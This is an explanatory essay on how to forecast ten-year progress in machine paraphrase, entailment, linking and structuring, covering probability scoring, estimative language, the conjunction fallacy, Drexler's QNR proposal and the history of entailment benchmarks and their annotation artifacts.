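# Forecasting advances in machine language understanding over ten years, and how uncertain such forecasts are

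## What exactly is being forecast?

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds programs to read, sort and produce human language. Forecasts about it are often broad, such as a claim that machines will, or will not, understand text far better in ten years. Nobody can check such a claim without first specifying what the machine must do and how well.

Four abilities cover much of what people mean by machine language understanding: recognising that two texts say the same thing (paraphrase), judging whether one text follows from another (entailment), connecting mentions and claims to what they refer to or bear on (linking), and turning free text into an explicit form such as a table or diagram (structuring). Researchers also divide the field in other ways, and a single product may need all four abilities at once.

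### Four abilities in one exchange

Suppose a town council closes Mill Street to cars on Saturdays for a summer trial and must then decide whether to continue. A resident called Anna writes to the local paper: "The council should keep Mill Street closed to cars on Saturdays. Most shops there took more money during the trial, according to the council's report." A week later Tom, who runs the hardware shop, replies: "The closure hurt trade on the street. My own takings fell every Saturday."

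"Mill Street ought to stay car-free on Saturdays" is an imperfect paraphrase of Anna's opening sentence because it leaves out the council, but most readers would accept it, and most researchers do too. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis (2009), in *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods*, count texts as paraphrases if they convey the same or almost the same information. They accept "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" as a restatement of "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge", even though the bridge might still be unfinished in the first sentence. Bhagat and Hovy, in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, point out that logic requires strict equivalence, while linguists accept approximate equivalence, which is hard to define.

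Counting shared words can't establish whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which have similar meanings but no words in common. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly every word in place. Context also matters, since "We met at the club" restates "We met at the nightclub" only if the speaker doesn't mean a sports club.

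Entailment runs in one direction. Anna's second sentence entails that some shops on Mill Street took more money during the trial, but "some shops took more money" does not entail that most did. The usual definition goes back to a 2005 competition, the Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. Its organisers wrote in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that one text entails another if people would typically infer the second from the first. This includes inferences that are very probable but not certain. For example, one item describes an airport shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the correct answer is that he died in 1993, although he could in theory have been badly wounded and died in 1994.

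This relation differs from logical entailment. Korman, Mack and colleagues observe in *Defining Textual Entailment* that "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France" only for a reader who knows where Paris is. Readers also draw conclusions from what a writer left unsaid. Anna wrote that "most" shops did better, so readers will gather that some did not, though her sentence would still be true if every shop had. Conversely, a contradiction logically implies every sentence, but no ordinary reader would infer every sentence from it.

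Some tests of language understanding ask people whether one sentence follows from another and treat the most common answer as correct. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy" and argues that it is reasonable for studying how people use language but gives no standard for saying that an inference is correct. Korman and colleagues would amend the definition of entailment to mean what a typical reader would be justified in inferring. A forecaster has to notice which definition a test uses, because a machine can come to agree with the majority of readers without reasoning any better than they do.

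Linking starts with identifying what words refer to. In Anna's letter, "there" means Mill Street, and "Mill Street" means the one in this town, not one of the hundreds of others. Her claim about takings needs a link to its source, the council's report, ideally to the page with the figures. Tom's claim that the closure hurt trade needs a link to Anna's because the two conflict, even though he never mentions her. Fact-checking is a closely related task. *Semantic Representation and Inference for NLP* (2021) describes a version in which the input is a claim with its speaker and the output is a verdict such as "false".

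Structuring puts the whole exchange into a form that a reader can take in at a glance, or that another program can search. Here it gives a small argument map:

- Main claim: the council should keep Mill Street closed to cars on Saturdays (Anna).
  - Support: most shops took more money during the trial (source: the council's report).
    - Objection: the closure hurt trade on the street (Tom).
      - Support: the hardware shop's takings fell every Saturday (source: Tom's own account).

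Other outputs are simpler. For example, a system might read that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak co-founded Apple in 1977 and extract only the relation "founder" between the people and the company.

### Why the abilities hang together

If two texts say the same thing, each should follow from the other, so one can treat paraphrase as entailment in both directions. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis write φ₁ and φ₂ for the meanings of two texts and B for the background knowledge that speakers share. The texts are paraphrases if (φ₁ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₂ and (φ₂ ∧ B) ⊨ φ₁, where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means "guarantees the truth of". Much of the difficulty comes from B. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if B contains the rule that a painting is its painter's work. The reverse entailment needs a further assumption, since people also create works by composing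 or writing.

People often call two sentences paraphrases even when they don't entail each other in both directions. Kovatchev (2022), in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level*, reports an experiment that he ran with Darina Gold and Torsten Zesch on 520 pairs of sentences. Ten paid online workers judged each pair for each relation, and a label needed at least six votes. The relations were judged in separate rounds so that answers about paraphrase would not influence answers about entailment. Of the pairs that entailed each other in both directions, 94% were also paraphrases, but only 64% of the paraphrases were entailments in both directions. Another 28% were entailments in one direction only, and in the remaining 8% the workers found no entailment. In one pair with no entailment, one sentence says that girls have a higher chance of a good education and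 the other says that they get one. The workers judged these to be paraphrases, though neither follows from the other. Kovatchev attributes the mismatch partly to the relaxed definition of paraphrase in the instructions, which is also the definition that most practical work uses. Two forecasts about "paraphrase" can therefore concern different tasks.

Still, the overlap is large enough for engineers to use. *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing* (2021) describes running an entailment model on a pair of sentences in both directions and keeping the pair only if the model detects entailment both ways. The paper also suggests using an entailment model when there is too little data to train a paraphrase model. Wang (2011), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Approaches to Recognizing Textual Entailment*, built a single framework for entailment, paraphrase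 and contradiction, which placed pairs of texts by how related, inconsistent and unequal they were.

Linking and structuring depend on the same judgements about entailment. To confirm that a report supports Anna's claim, a system has to decide whether the report entails it. To fill a table of attacks on civilians, it has to see that "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian". The organisers of the PASCAL challenge recast a structuring task as an entailment question in this way. Progress on one ability therefore tends to help the others. Forecasts about the four are also not independent, because somebody who is badly wrong about entailment will probably be wrong about the rest in the same direction.

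### From "a significant advance" to a question with an answer

"Machines will make a significant advance in language understanding by 2036" specifies only a date, so two people could agree on every fact about the machines of 2036 and still dispute whether the forecast had come true. A forecast also needs a measure (what to count), a threshold (how much is enough) and resolution criteria (the rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event has happened). The criteria name the evidence and the judge. They also have to cover what happens if a test's maintainers revise or withdraw it, which could well happen over ten years. The organisers of the 2005 challenge wrote that their task definition and evaluation methods were "clearly not mature yet" and that they expected both to change.

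The table gives three versions of the question "Will machines be able to map a local policy debate like the one over Mill Street?" The thresholds are illustrative.

| Version | What must happen by 31 December 2036 | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A system draws the correct map for at least 90% of the exchanges in a fixed, public test set | The results that the test's maintainers publish |
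| Parity with trained annotators | On 500 exchanges written after the system's release, it matches an expert panel at least as often as trained annotators do | A blind comparison by an independent group |
| Reliable everyday use | At least 50 councils rely on such maps without a person checking each one, and fewer than 1 map in 100 contains a serious error | A survey of councils and an audit of a random sample |

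The date when machines do well on a language test can be years away from the date when they do equally well in everyday use. Developers can keep working on a test that stays the same, and its mix of cases may differ from that of ordinary life. The 2005 entailment challenge had equal numbers of true and false pairs and favoured non-trivial ones, and its organisers warned that scores on it "do not predict directly the performance figures within a particular application".

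The mix of connected and unconnected pairs can greatly affect how many of a system's reported links are real. Suppose a system judges whether one claim bears on another and is right 95% of the time for both kinds of pair. On a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of the links it reports are real. If the same system judges 10,000 pairs of claims from a public consultation, of which only 100 are connected, it finds 95 of those links but also reports 495 among the other 9,900 pairs. About five in six of its reported links are then wrong.

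Errors also accumulate. The Mill Street map depends on about nine separate judgements: four claims, three relations between them and two sources. If each judgement has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole map is right only 63% of the time.

Parity with human annotators is also complicated to define, because people disagree. In Kovatchev's experiment, average agreement was 87% on paraphrase and 83% on entailment, and all ten workers agreed on only a fifth of the pairs that at least half of them called paraphrases. His workers were not specialists, and trained annotators might agree more often. Still, "as good as people" can be a lower threshold than it sounds, and 99% agreement may be more than any two people reach.

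Everyday use requires reliability and customers who prefer the new tool to what they already have. Programs that let people question a database in plain English are a cautionary example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014) traces them back to systems such as LUNAR, which answered questions about moon rocks fairly robustly in 1972. Numerous systems followed for navies, banks and insurers. But according to the entry, they still had little commercial impact four decades later, because they generally lacked the reliability and some of the functions of ordinary database access.

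The three events may not happen in the order the table lists them. A benchmark could fall out of use before any system scores 90% on it, while councils adopt a decent tool that nobody tested on it.

### Probabilities, dates and scores

A useful forecast states a probability. One forecaster might consistently give the benchmark version a 90% chance by the end of 2036, parity 60% and everyday use 25%. Weather forecasters argued over this practice long ago, and Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's 1993 judgement that leaving out the uncertainty generally does the greatest possible damage to a forecast's quality and value.

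A forecaster can also express the same beliefs as a median arrival date, the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. Someone who gives parity a 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2033, 60% by 2036 and 80% by 2050 has a median of 2033, but isn't predicting that parity will arrive in that year. Another forecaster could have the same median but be nearly certain that parity will come between 2032 and 2034.

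A figure like 60% might start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in a chosen set of past cases called the reference class. If systems had matched human annotators on 12 of 20 earlier language benchmarks within ten years of each benchmark's launch, 60% would be a natural first guess. The estimate depends heavily on which reference class is chosen. For the question about councils, a record of how often public offices adopt new software might be a better guide than any list of benchmarks, and it could point to a far lower number.

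A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau checked the calibration of a series of 85 rain forecasts by grouping them into five bands by stated probability. It rained no more than half the time in any band, even the 80% to 100% band, so the forecaster was too confident of rain.

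Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also proposed the score that now bears his name. For yes-or-no questions the modern form is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that by the end of 2036 machines have passed the benchmark and reached parity, but few councils rely on them. The forecaster who said 90%, 60% and 25% scores (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.25²)/3, or about 0.08. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and declaring all three certain would have scored 0.33.

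Brier's original formula also counted the "no" side of each question, so its scores are twice as large as modern ones. The score rewards distinguishing between cases as well as calibration. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on his scale (0.21 on the modern one). The actual forecasts, which distinguished wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at 0.19 on his scale.

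The Brier score, where lower is better, also discourages forecasters from overstating their confidence. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Over ten years, the harder problem is a shortage of results. Three questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck, particularly when they all depend on the same technology, and any that resolve as "no" will do so only at the deadline.

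## What is the difference between calling an advance plausible and expecting it?

An advance is plausible if it has a credible route and no known decisive obstacle, and expected if it is more likely than not to arrive by a stated date. Someone can think it plausible that councils will rely on machine-made argument maps by 2036 and still bet against it. Van der Helm pointed out in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (2006) that even people who study the future for a living tend to use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably.

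### Four claims and the evidence for each

The last Mill Street question is whether, by the end of 2036, at least 50 councils will rely on machine-made maps of local debates without a person checking each map. Someone might answer that this is possible, plausible, expected or certain.

Calling an advance possible means only that it contradicts nothing people know, so the claim can rest on little evidence. Human clerks can already draw such maps, so the task is not logically or physically impossible. But some targets fail even this test. For example, if readers split 80 to 20 on whether one sentence follows from another, no system can agree with more than 80% of them.

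To call an advance plausible, a forecaster needs evidence that it could be reached, such as a working prototype, a solution to a similar problem, or an explanation of each remaining step. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek and colleagues (2013) say a scenario should have enough evidence to count as "occurrable". They propose a set of indications for judging this and apply them to scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. For the council maps, the indications might include a prototype that handles short exchanges, a way to audit its errors, and councils with the money and legal power to use it. The forecaster also has to look for obstacles, since a lack of known obstacles means little if nobody has looked hard for them.

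Expecting an advance requires a date and evidence about how often and how fast similar advances happen. Base rates, trends, budgets and the ways the project could fail are all relevant. If the base rate is high enough, a forecaster may expect an advance without knowing how it will be achieved. An advance with a clear route may still have only a 10% chance because few people are working on it or nobody wants to buy it.

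Certainty requires evidence that rules out every alternative. Almost nothing about councils in 2036 meets that standard, since the supplier could go bankrupt or a court could forbid the practice.

### Words that hide the odds

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

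Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart that tied five phrases to numbers:

| Phrase | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent and his colleagues kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned attaching modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct" to it. Kent counted "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for "possible", so by his rule "machines could map policy debates by 2036" gives no odds. He wanted "we expect" to go with "probable", which meant a chance of around 75%, higher than "more likely than not" requires.

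Some of his colleagues objected that this gave ordinary language a bogus precision. Kent called them the "poets", but he conceded that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he chose his words. He gave up on getting the whole office to adopt a fixed vocabulary. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey by his fellow analyst Wark, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

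Kent also noticed that the chart's terms can mislead even when used correctly. A 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but the chart's term for it, "probably not", sounds like a dismissal. This matters for ten-year technology forecasts because many of the advances worth preparing for may have chances of 10% to 40%. Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving a number, provided they have some basis for it.

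### Why a detailed story persuades

One forecast might say that councils will rely on machine-made argument maps by 2036. Another might add that a newspaper group will open its archive to developers and that training on its letters pages will make the maps reliable. The second forecast seems easier to believe because it explains how the advance would come about, but it must be less probable than the first unless councils could come to rely on the maps in no other way.

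The rule behind this is that for any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

where P means "the probability of". The second factor is at most 1, so adding B can never raise the total. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break the rule, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Most respondents ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When the researchers removed the character sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

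A causal link can have the same effect as a character sketch. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer was chosen by 58%. When the researchers changed the question so that the man over 55 was a different, unrelated person, the share of errors fell to 29%. Age helps to explain a heart attack, which apparently made the combination seem more likely.

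Professional forecasters made the error too. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

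In these forecasters' defence, the two groups saw different questions, and the mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a danger the first had overlooked. In that case, the main mistake was the first group's failure to imagine it. This defence is weaker for the heart-attack problem, where each student saw both options side by side.

A different objection is that people take "probable" to mean something like "believable". Tversky and Kahneman tested this with a bet that avoided the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students to choose a sequence of colours that would win them $25 if it came up in 20 rolls. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. Of the students who played for real money, 65% still chose the longer sequence, whose share of greens was more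 typical of the die.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for this approach but less for Gigerenzer's wish to overturn the original findings. A forecaster can use the technique without settling the dispute, by asking, "Of 100 technologies with a prototype like this one, how many were in routine use ten years later?" It is harder to answer that question with a story than to answer one about the probability of a single advance.

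It is especially easy to overestimate the probability of a long chain of events. Suppose a route to reliable argument maps has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. Each step is expected to succeed, but the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios makes such a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

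The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, notes that any specific scenario has an infinitesimal probability, but that people can still judge one cluster of similar scenarios more or less likely than another. The essay *Burdensome Details* advises forecasters to ask where each detail came from and to drop those that lack support of their own.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can be useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and helping to set bounds on its probability. A good story can therefore establish that an advance is plausible, but forecasters go wrong when they judge the advance's probability by how convincing the story feels.

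### One advance or all four?

Suppose that significant advances in paraphrase, entailment, linking and structuring each have a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. A careful forecaster would call each one plausible but not expect it. The chance that at least one arrives depends on how correlated they are.

Suppose four advances each have a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. If they are independent, the chance that none arrives is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the chance that at least one arrives is 59%. A forecaster should therefore expect at least one advance without expecting any particular one. The chance that all four arrive is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

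If the four advances are fully correlated, so that one breakthrough would bring all of them and none would happen without it, the chance of at least one and the chance of all four are both 20%. Compared with the case where the advances are independent, the chance of at least one is about two thirds lower, and the chance of all four is more than a hundred times higher.

The truth is probably in between, because the four abilities share methods but also have separate difficulties. For example, suppose a generally better method has a 25% chance of appearing, and each advance has a 50% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each advance still has a 20% chance overall (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1). The chance of at least one advance is then about 49%, and the chance of all four is about 1.6%.

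"Significant advances are plausible in all four areas" is consistent with each of these cases. A reader who takes it to mean that all four will probably arrive is inferring far too much, even if the forecaster was right that each is plausible. The opposite mistake is to conclude that little will change because no single advance is likely.

### A proposal argued from plausibility

In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, K. Eric Drexler (2021), an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a new medium for machines to store and share knowledge. Modern language software represents a word or passage as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network learns from examples. Passages with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Drexler suggested connecting embeddings into graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, like a family tree. He called these graphs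 quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs.

A QNR of the Mill Street letters might have points for the street, the closure, Anna's claim about takings and Tom's objection, with links showing how they relate. The points would hold embeddings instead of words, so they could also carry information that is hard to put into words, such as what the street looks like. The proposal involves all four language abilities. A system would have to structure the letters to produce the graph, and could then link them to other knowledge, identify claims that meant the same thing, and reason about what followed from them.

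Drexler first argues that QNRs can express everything that ordinary language can, and more, because embeddings can represent any word and much else, and graphs can represent the structure of any sentence as well as structures that no sentence has. He did not treat this claim about what is possible as settling what would work best. He wrote that the stronger claim, that QNRs can greatly outperform natural language in practice, needed a wider discussion. He gave one in a 175-page report, *QNRs* (2021), which describes how systems might translate large bodies of text into the new form and then combine, correct and extend the contents.

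Drexler pointed to parts that already existed to show that the idea was plausible. Neural networks could already process graphs, and one of Alibaba's online marketplaces could quickly search billions of embeddings. Google's translation service handled more than 30 trillion words a year, while GPT-3, then a leading language model, had been trained on about 300 billion. These examples are good evidence that there was a route to translating a huge library into QNRs and that scale alone was not a decisive obstacle.

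The prospectus is much weaker evidence that QNRs would arrive by any particular date. It contains no dates, probabilities or performance thresholds. Its central sentences use "can" and "could potentially", for example in suggesting that QNRs could complement or replace the large general-purpose models of the time. Kent would have read that as "possible", with no odds attached. Drexler later went further and judged it likely that QNRs would be widespread in future AI systems, but he still gave no date. He reasoned that the same design would meet several needs, including more efficient storage of facts, shared memory and better reasoning. Developers might want QNRs for those reasons, but they could also meet the same needs in other ways, such as by improving systems that work with plain text.

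Some readers could not find a precise definition of a QNR, or work out how a system would turn a whole encyclopedia article into one without human help. Another pointed out that Drexler's prospectus did not mention drift, although both natural languages and neural representations commonly change over time. A deeper criticism challenged Drexler's hope that QNRs would be easier for people to inspect than existing models. If an opaque model does well because it learns things that people can't easily describe, forcing part of it into a tidy graph may only push the obscure knowledge into the rest. Drexler replied that it matters where a system keeps its knowledge. Many specialised programs could draw on a large shared store, and each would need to hold only what its own task required.

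The style of the work also made it easier to misread. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a guide to his writing, describes it as abstract and dense, and warns that people often mistake his arguments for simpler ones. One sympathetic reader of the QNR report admitted having trouble understanding parts of it, but still thought that such ideas might bring AI services close to human level in about a decade, a timeline that the reader added.

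Developers have since built systems that resemble parts of the proposal. In 2021, researchers were studying programs that search stored documents by comparing embeddings and pass the results to a language model. Such programs are now common, but they mostly keep the documents as ordinary text and use the embeddings as an index. Other programs extract graphs of people, places and claims from documents, usually labeled with words. OpenCog Hyperon, a design that Ben Goertzel and colleagues described in 2023, combines graphs with neural networks. None of these amounts to the vast machine-written library that Drexler had in mind.

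Drexler wrote in a footnote that there is no sharp line between QNRs and existing representations, and that QNRs were arguably already in use. Supporters could therefore say that the proposal had come true by 2021, and sceptics could still deny it. A forecast would need a much narrower question, such as whether, by the end of 2036, a system that reads from a library of QNRs will answer a fixed set of factual questions more accurately than an equally expensive system that reads plain text. Drexler's argument makes "yes" plausible, but a probability would have to rest on other evidence, such as how often new formats have displaced established ones.

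### Deciding without a reliable probability

Some planners refuse to put probabilities on distant futures at all. In the early 1970s, General Electric and the oil company Shell began using scenarios. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, General Electric's team described four futures for American consumer markets by 1980 and gave them intuitive probabilities, while Shell's team described two futures for oil to the year 2000 and gave them none. Shell's planners objected that probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can make because some developments have not yet been imagined.

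In *What's the worst case?*, Betz makes a related argument about climate change. Where scientists can't reliably estimate probabilities, he thinks they should work out which outcomes are possible, including the worst one, and distinguish between kinds of possibility. By giving an invented number such as 37%, they would imply knowledge they don't have.

Some formal theories separate plausibility from expectation. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be by each outcome instead of how probable they thought it. Someone who knew nothing about an advance would be unsurprised whether it came or not. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, applies the mathematical theory of possibility to the distant future. Each event gets a degree of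 possibility between 0 and 1, which can be read as an upper limit on its probability. Both "it arrives by 2036" and "it does not" can have a possibility of 1, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. A forecaster can therefore express ignorance without claiming that the probability is 50%.

The usual reply is that people still have to act. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) argues that scenarios without probabilities are of limited use because policymakers need to know which dangers are pressing and which are remote. Investors need probabilities too, since the price of an asset depends on what they expect to earn from it.

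Two decisions for a council show why. In the first, it can spend 1 unit of money now to store residents' letters in a machine-readable form. If reliable argument maps arrive within ten years, this will save it 20 units. Otherwise, the money is wasted. If the probability of arrival is p, the average gain is 20p − 1 units, which is positive when p is above 5%. At 10%, the average gain is 1 unit, so the preparation is worthwhile even though the advance is unlikely.

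In the second decision, the council considers closing the office that reads the letters, assuming that machines will take over. It gains 5 if the advance comes and loses 10 if it does not. The average result is 5p − 10(1 − p), or 15p − 10, which is positive only when p is above two thirds (about 67%). At 60%, the council should expect the advance but still reject the plan, because it would lose 1 on average.

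If the council chooses to prepare, it is acting as though the probability is at least 5%, even if nobody has written down a number. This supports the claim that decisions imply probabilities, but only loosely. A rough range of 10% to 50% settles both questions, since all of it lies above 5% and below 67%, so the council doesn't need to know whether p is 12% or 37%. Shell's objection is also weaker here than it was for the future of oil, because a yes-or-no question with clear resolution criteria has a complete list of outcomes by design, and only their probabilities are in doubt.

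A range of 2% to 50% would be harder to use, because it includes the 5% threshold. The council could then compare its possible regrets, which are 1 unit if it prepares and the advance doesn't come, and 19 if the advance comes and it hasn't prepared. This comparison favours preparing and doesn't require a probability. But by the same reasoning, the council should prepare for every conceivable advance with similar costs and benefits, however far-fetched, and a thousand such precautions would cost 1,000 units. To choose among these precautions, the council has to judge that some advances are more likely than others.

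Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning*, argue that the field should move beyond choosing between plausibility and probability and try richer ways of combining them. The council might use scenarios to find advances it would otherwise miss, and estimate probabilities only precisely enough to tell whether they fall above or below each threshold.

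## How fast did machines improve at paraphrase and entailment?

Most of the measured improvement at entailment came over a short period. BERT, a language model released in 2018, chose the right label for 86.7% of the sentence pairs in a standard test called MultiNLI. T5, released in 2019, reached 92.2%, which cut the share of wrong answers by about two fifths in roughly a year. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) collected these scores, and T5's was still the highest in its comparison seven years later.

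Those figures alone would suggest that machines had nearly mastered entailment by 2019, or that progress then stopped, only if the score reflects how well machines recognize entailment.

### The record since 2005

The PASCAL challenge of 2005 began a series, running until 2011, in which systems judged whether one text (the premise) entailed another (the hypothesis). A 2008 version used three labels: entailment, contradiction, and neutral for everything else. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), who trace this history, also describe an older collection, FraCaS, from 1996. It has 346 carefully built problems on topics such as negation and quantifiers, but the project tested no systems on them, and no study used even part of the collection until 2009.

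GLUE is a 2018 collection of nine language tests, one of which combines items from four of the PASCAL challenges. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, report that systems had by then approached or passed human performance on all nine. In 2019 the organisers of a successor, SuperGLUE, asked researchers for harder tasks, but had to leave out most of the submissions because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). BERT left clear room for improvement on eight tasks, but newer systems had effectively eliminated it by 2021.

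SNLI, the Stanford corpus of 2015, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises came from image captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The best SNLI score reported in *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) is 94.7%, a 2024 result from a version of T5 with extra training on synthetic examples. MultiNLI followed in 2018 and covers ten genres of written and spoken English.

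Researchers then began writing test items to be hard for models. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI, 2020), annotators read a premise and wrote a hypothesis that they hoped a leading model would get wrong, and other annotators checked the result. The researchers added these items to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoBERTa, a 2019 improvement on BERT, scored 48.9% on the second round and 44.4% on the third. Guessing among the three labels gets about 33%. The paper's own results imply that a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tiny by 2026 standards, gets between 54% and 59% on the third round.

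Specialised tests came later. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports results on a 2024 dataset that Sadat and Caragea built from five computer-science journals. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025), three people with mathematical training each wrote an entailment, a contradiction and a neutral hypothesis for each of 31 sentences from research abstracts, which gave 279 pairs.

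| Test | Format and size | Human comparison | Machine score and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL challenges (2005–2011) | Two labels, later also three | Human baseline within GLUE | Near or above the human level by 2021 |
| SNLI (2015) | Three labels, about 570,000 pairs | Trained models generally match people on items of the same kind | 94.7% (2024) |
| MultiNLI (2018) | Three labels, ten genres | Trained models approach or pass people | 92.2% (2019) |
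| ANLI (2020) | Three labels, 1,000 to 1,200 test items a round | Other annotators verified the items | Third round: 44.4% (2019 model), 54% to 59% (small 2026 model) |
| Science pairs (2024) | Sentence pairs from five journals | Experts 89.3, non-experts 79.8 (F1) | 77.2 (F1, 2024) |
| Mathematics pairs (2025) | Three labels, 279 pairs | Mathematicians agreed with each other on 90% of 89 other pairs | 91.0% (2025) |

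F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

T5's developers trained it for the MultiNLI task, whereas Dikaios and colleagues later tested five small models that anyone can download, giving them only a plain instruction and at most 15 worked examples. The best of these, Gemma 2 9B, scored 80.9%, more than 11 points below T5, and the weakest scored 50.4%. Sorting the results by date would therefore misleadingly suggest that machines had got worse. A question about scores in 2036 has to state whether developers may train on the test's own material.

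Published scores also become scarcer as the models become more capable. Dikaios and colleagues note that developers now prefer broader tests of knowledge and reasoning and seldom report scores on the traditional entailment sets. A missing score for a leading model is therefore not evidence that it would do badly.

Paraphrase has its own tests, including the Microsoft paraphrase corpus, Quora question pairs and the adversarial set PAWS. A system's entailment score doesn't necessarily predict how well it will do on them, because people often accept two sentences as paraphrases even when one doesn't entail the other. Entailment tests can still give indirect evidence about paraphrase if researchers reword an item and see whether the system's answer changes.

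### How a score can rise without the ability

In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. According to Boufouss and colleagues, it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI items and 53% of MultiNLI items. A hypothesis alone doesn't show whether it follows from its premise, so the classifier must have learned patterns in how crowdworkers write. For example, a negative word in the hypothesis makes some labels much more likely than others.

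Suppose, as a rough approximation, that some hypotheses reveal their label and that the classifier guesses among three labels on the rest. Its score of 67% on SNLI then implies that about half of the hypotheses there reveal their label, and its 53% on MultiNLI implies that about three in ten do. A system that scored 90% on SNLI and got all of those items right would be right on only about 80% of the others.

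Gururangan and colleagues also picked out a "hard" subset of SNLI without these clues. Ignatev and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained for entailment and OpenAI's GPT-4o on samples of 276 easy hypotheses and 285 hard ones. GPT-4o was given a picture generated from the premise instead of its words. Both models did considerably worse on the hard items. But BLEU, a formula that only counts matching runs of words, did better on them, so word overlap apparently remained a shortcut in the hard subset.

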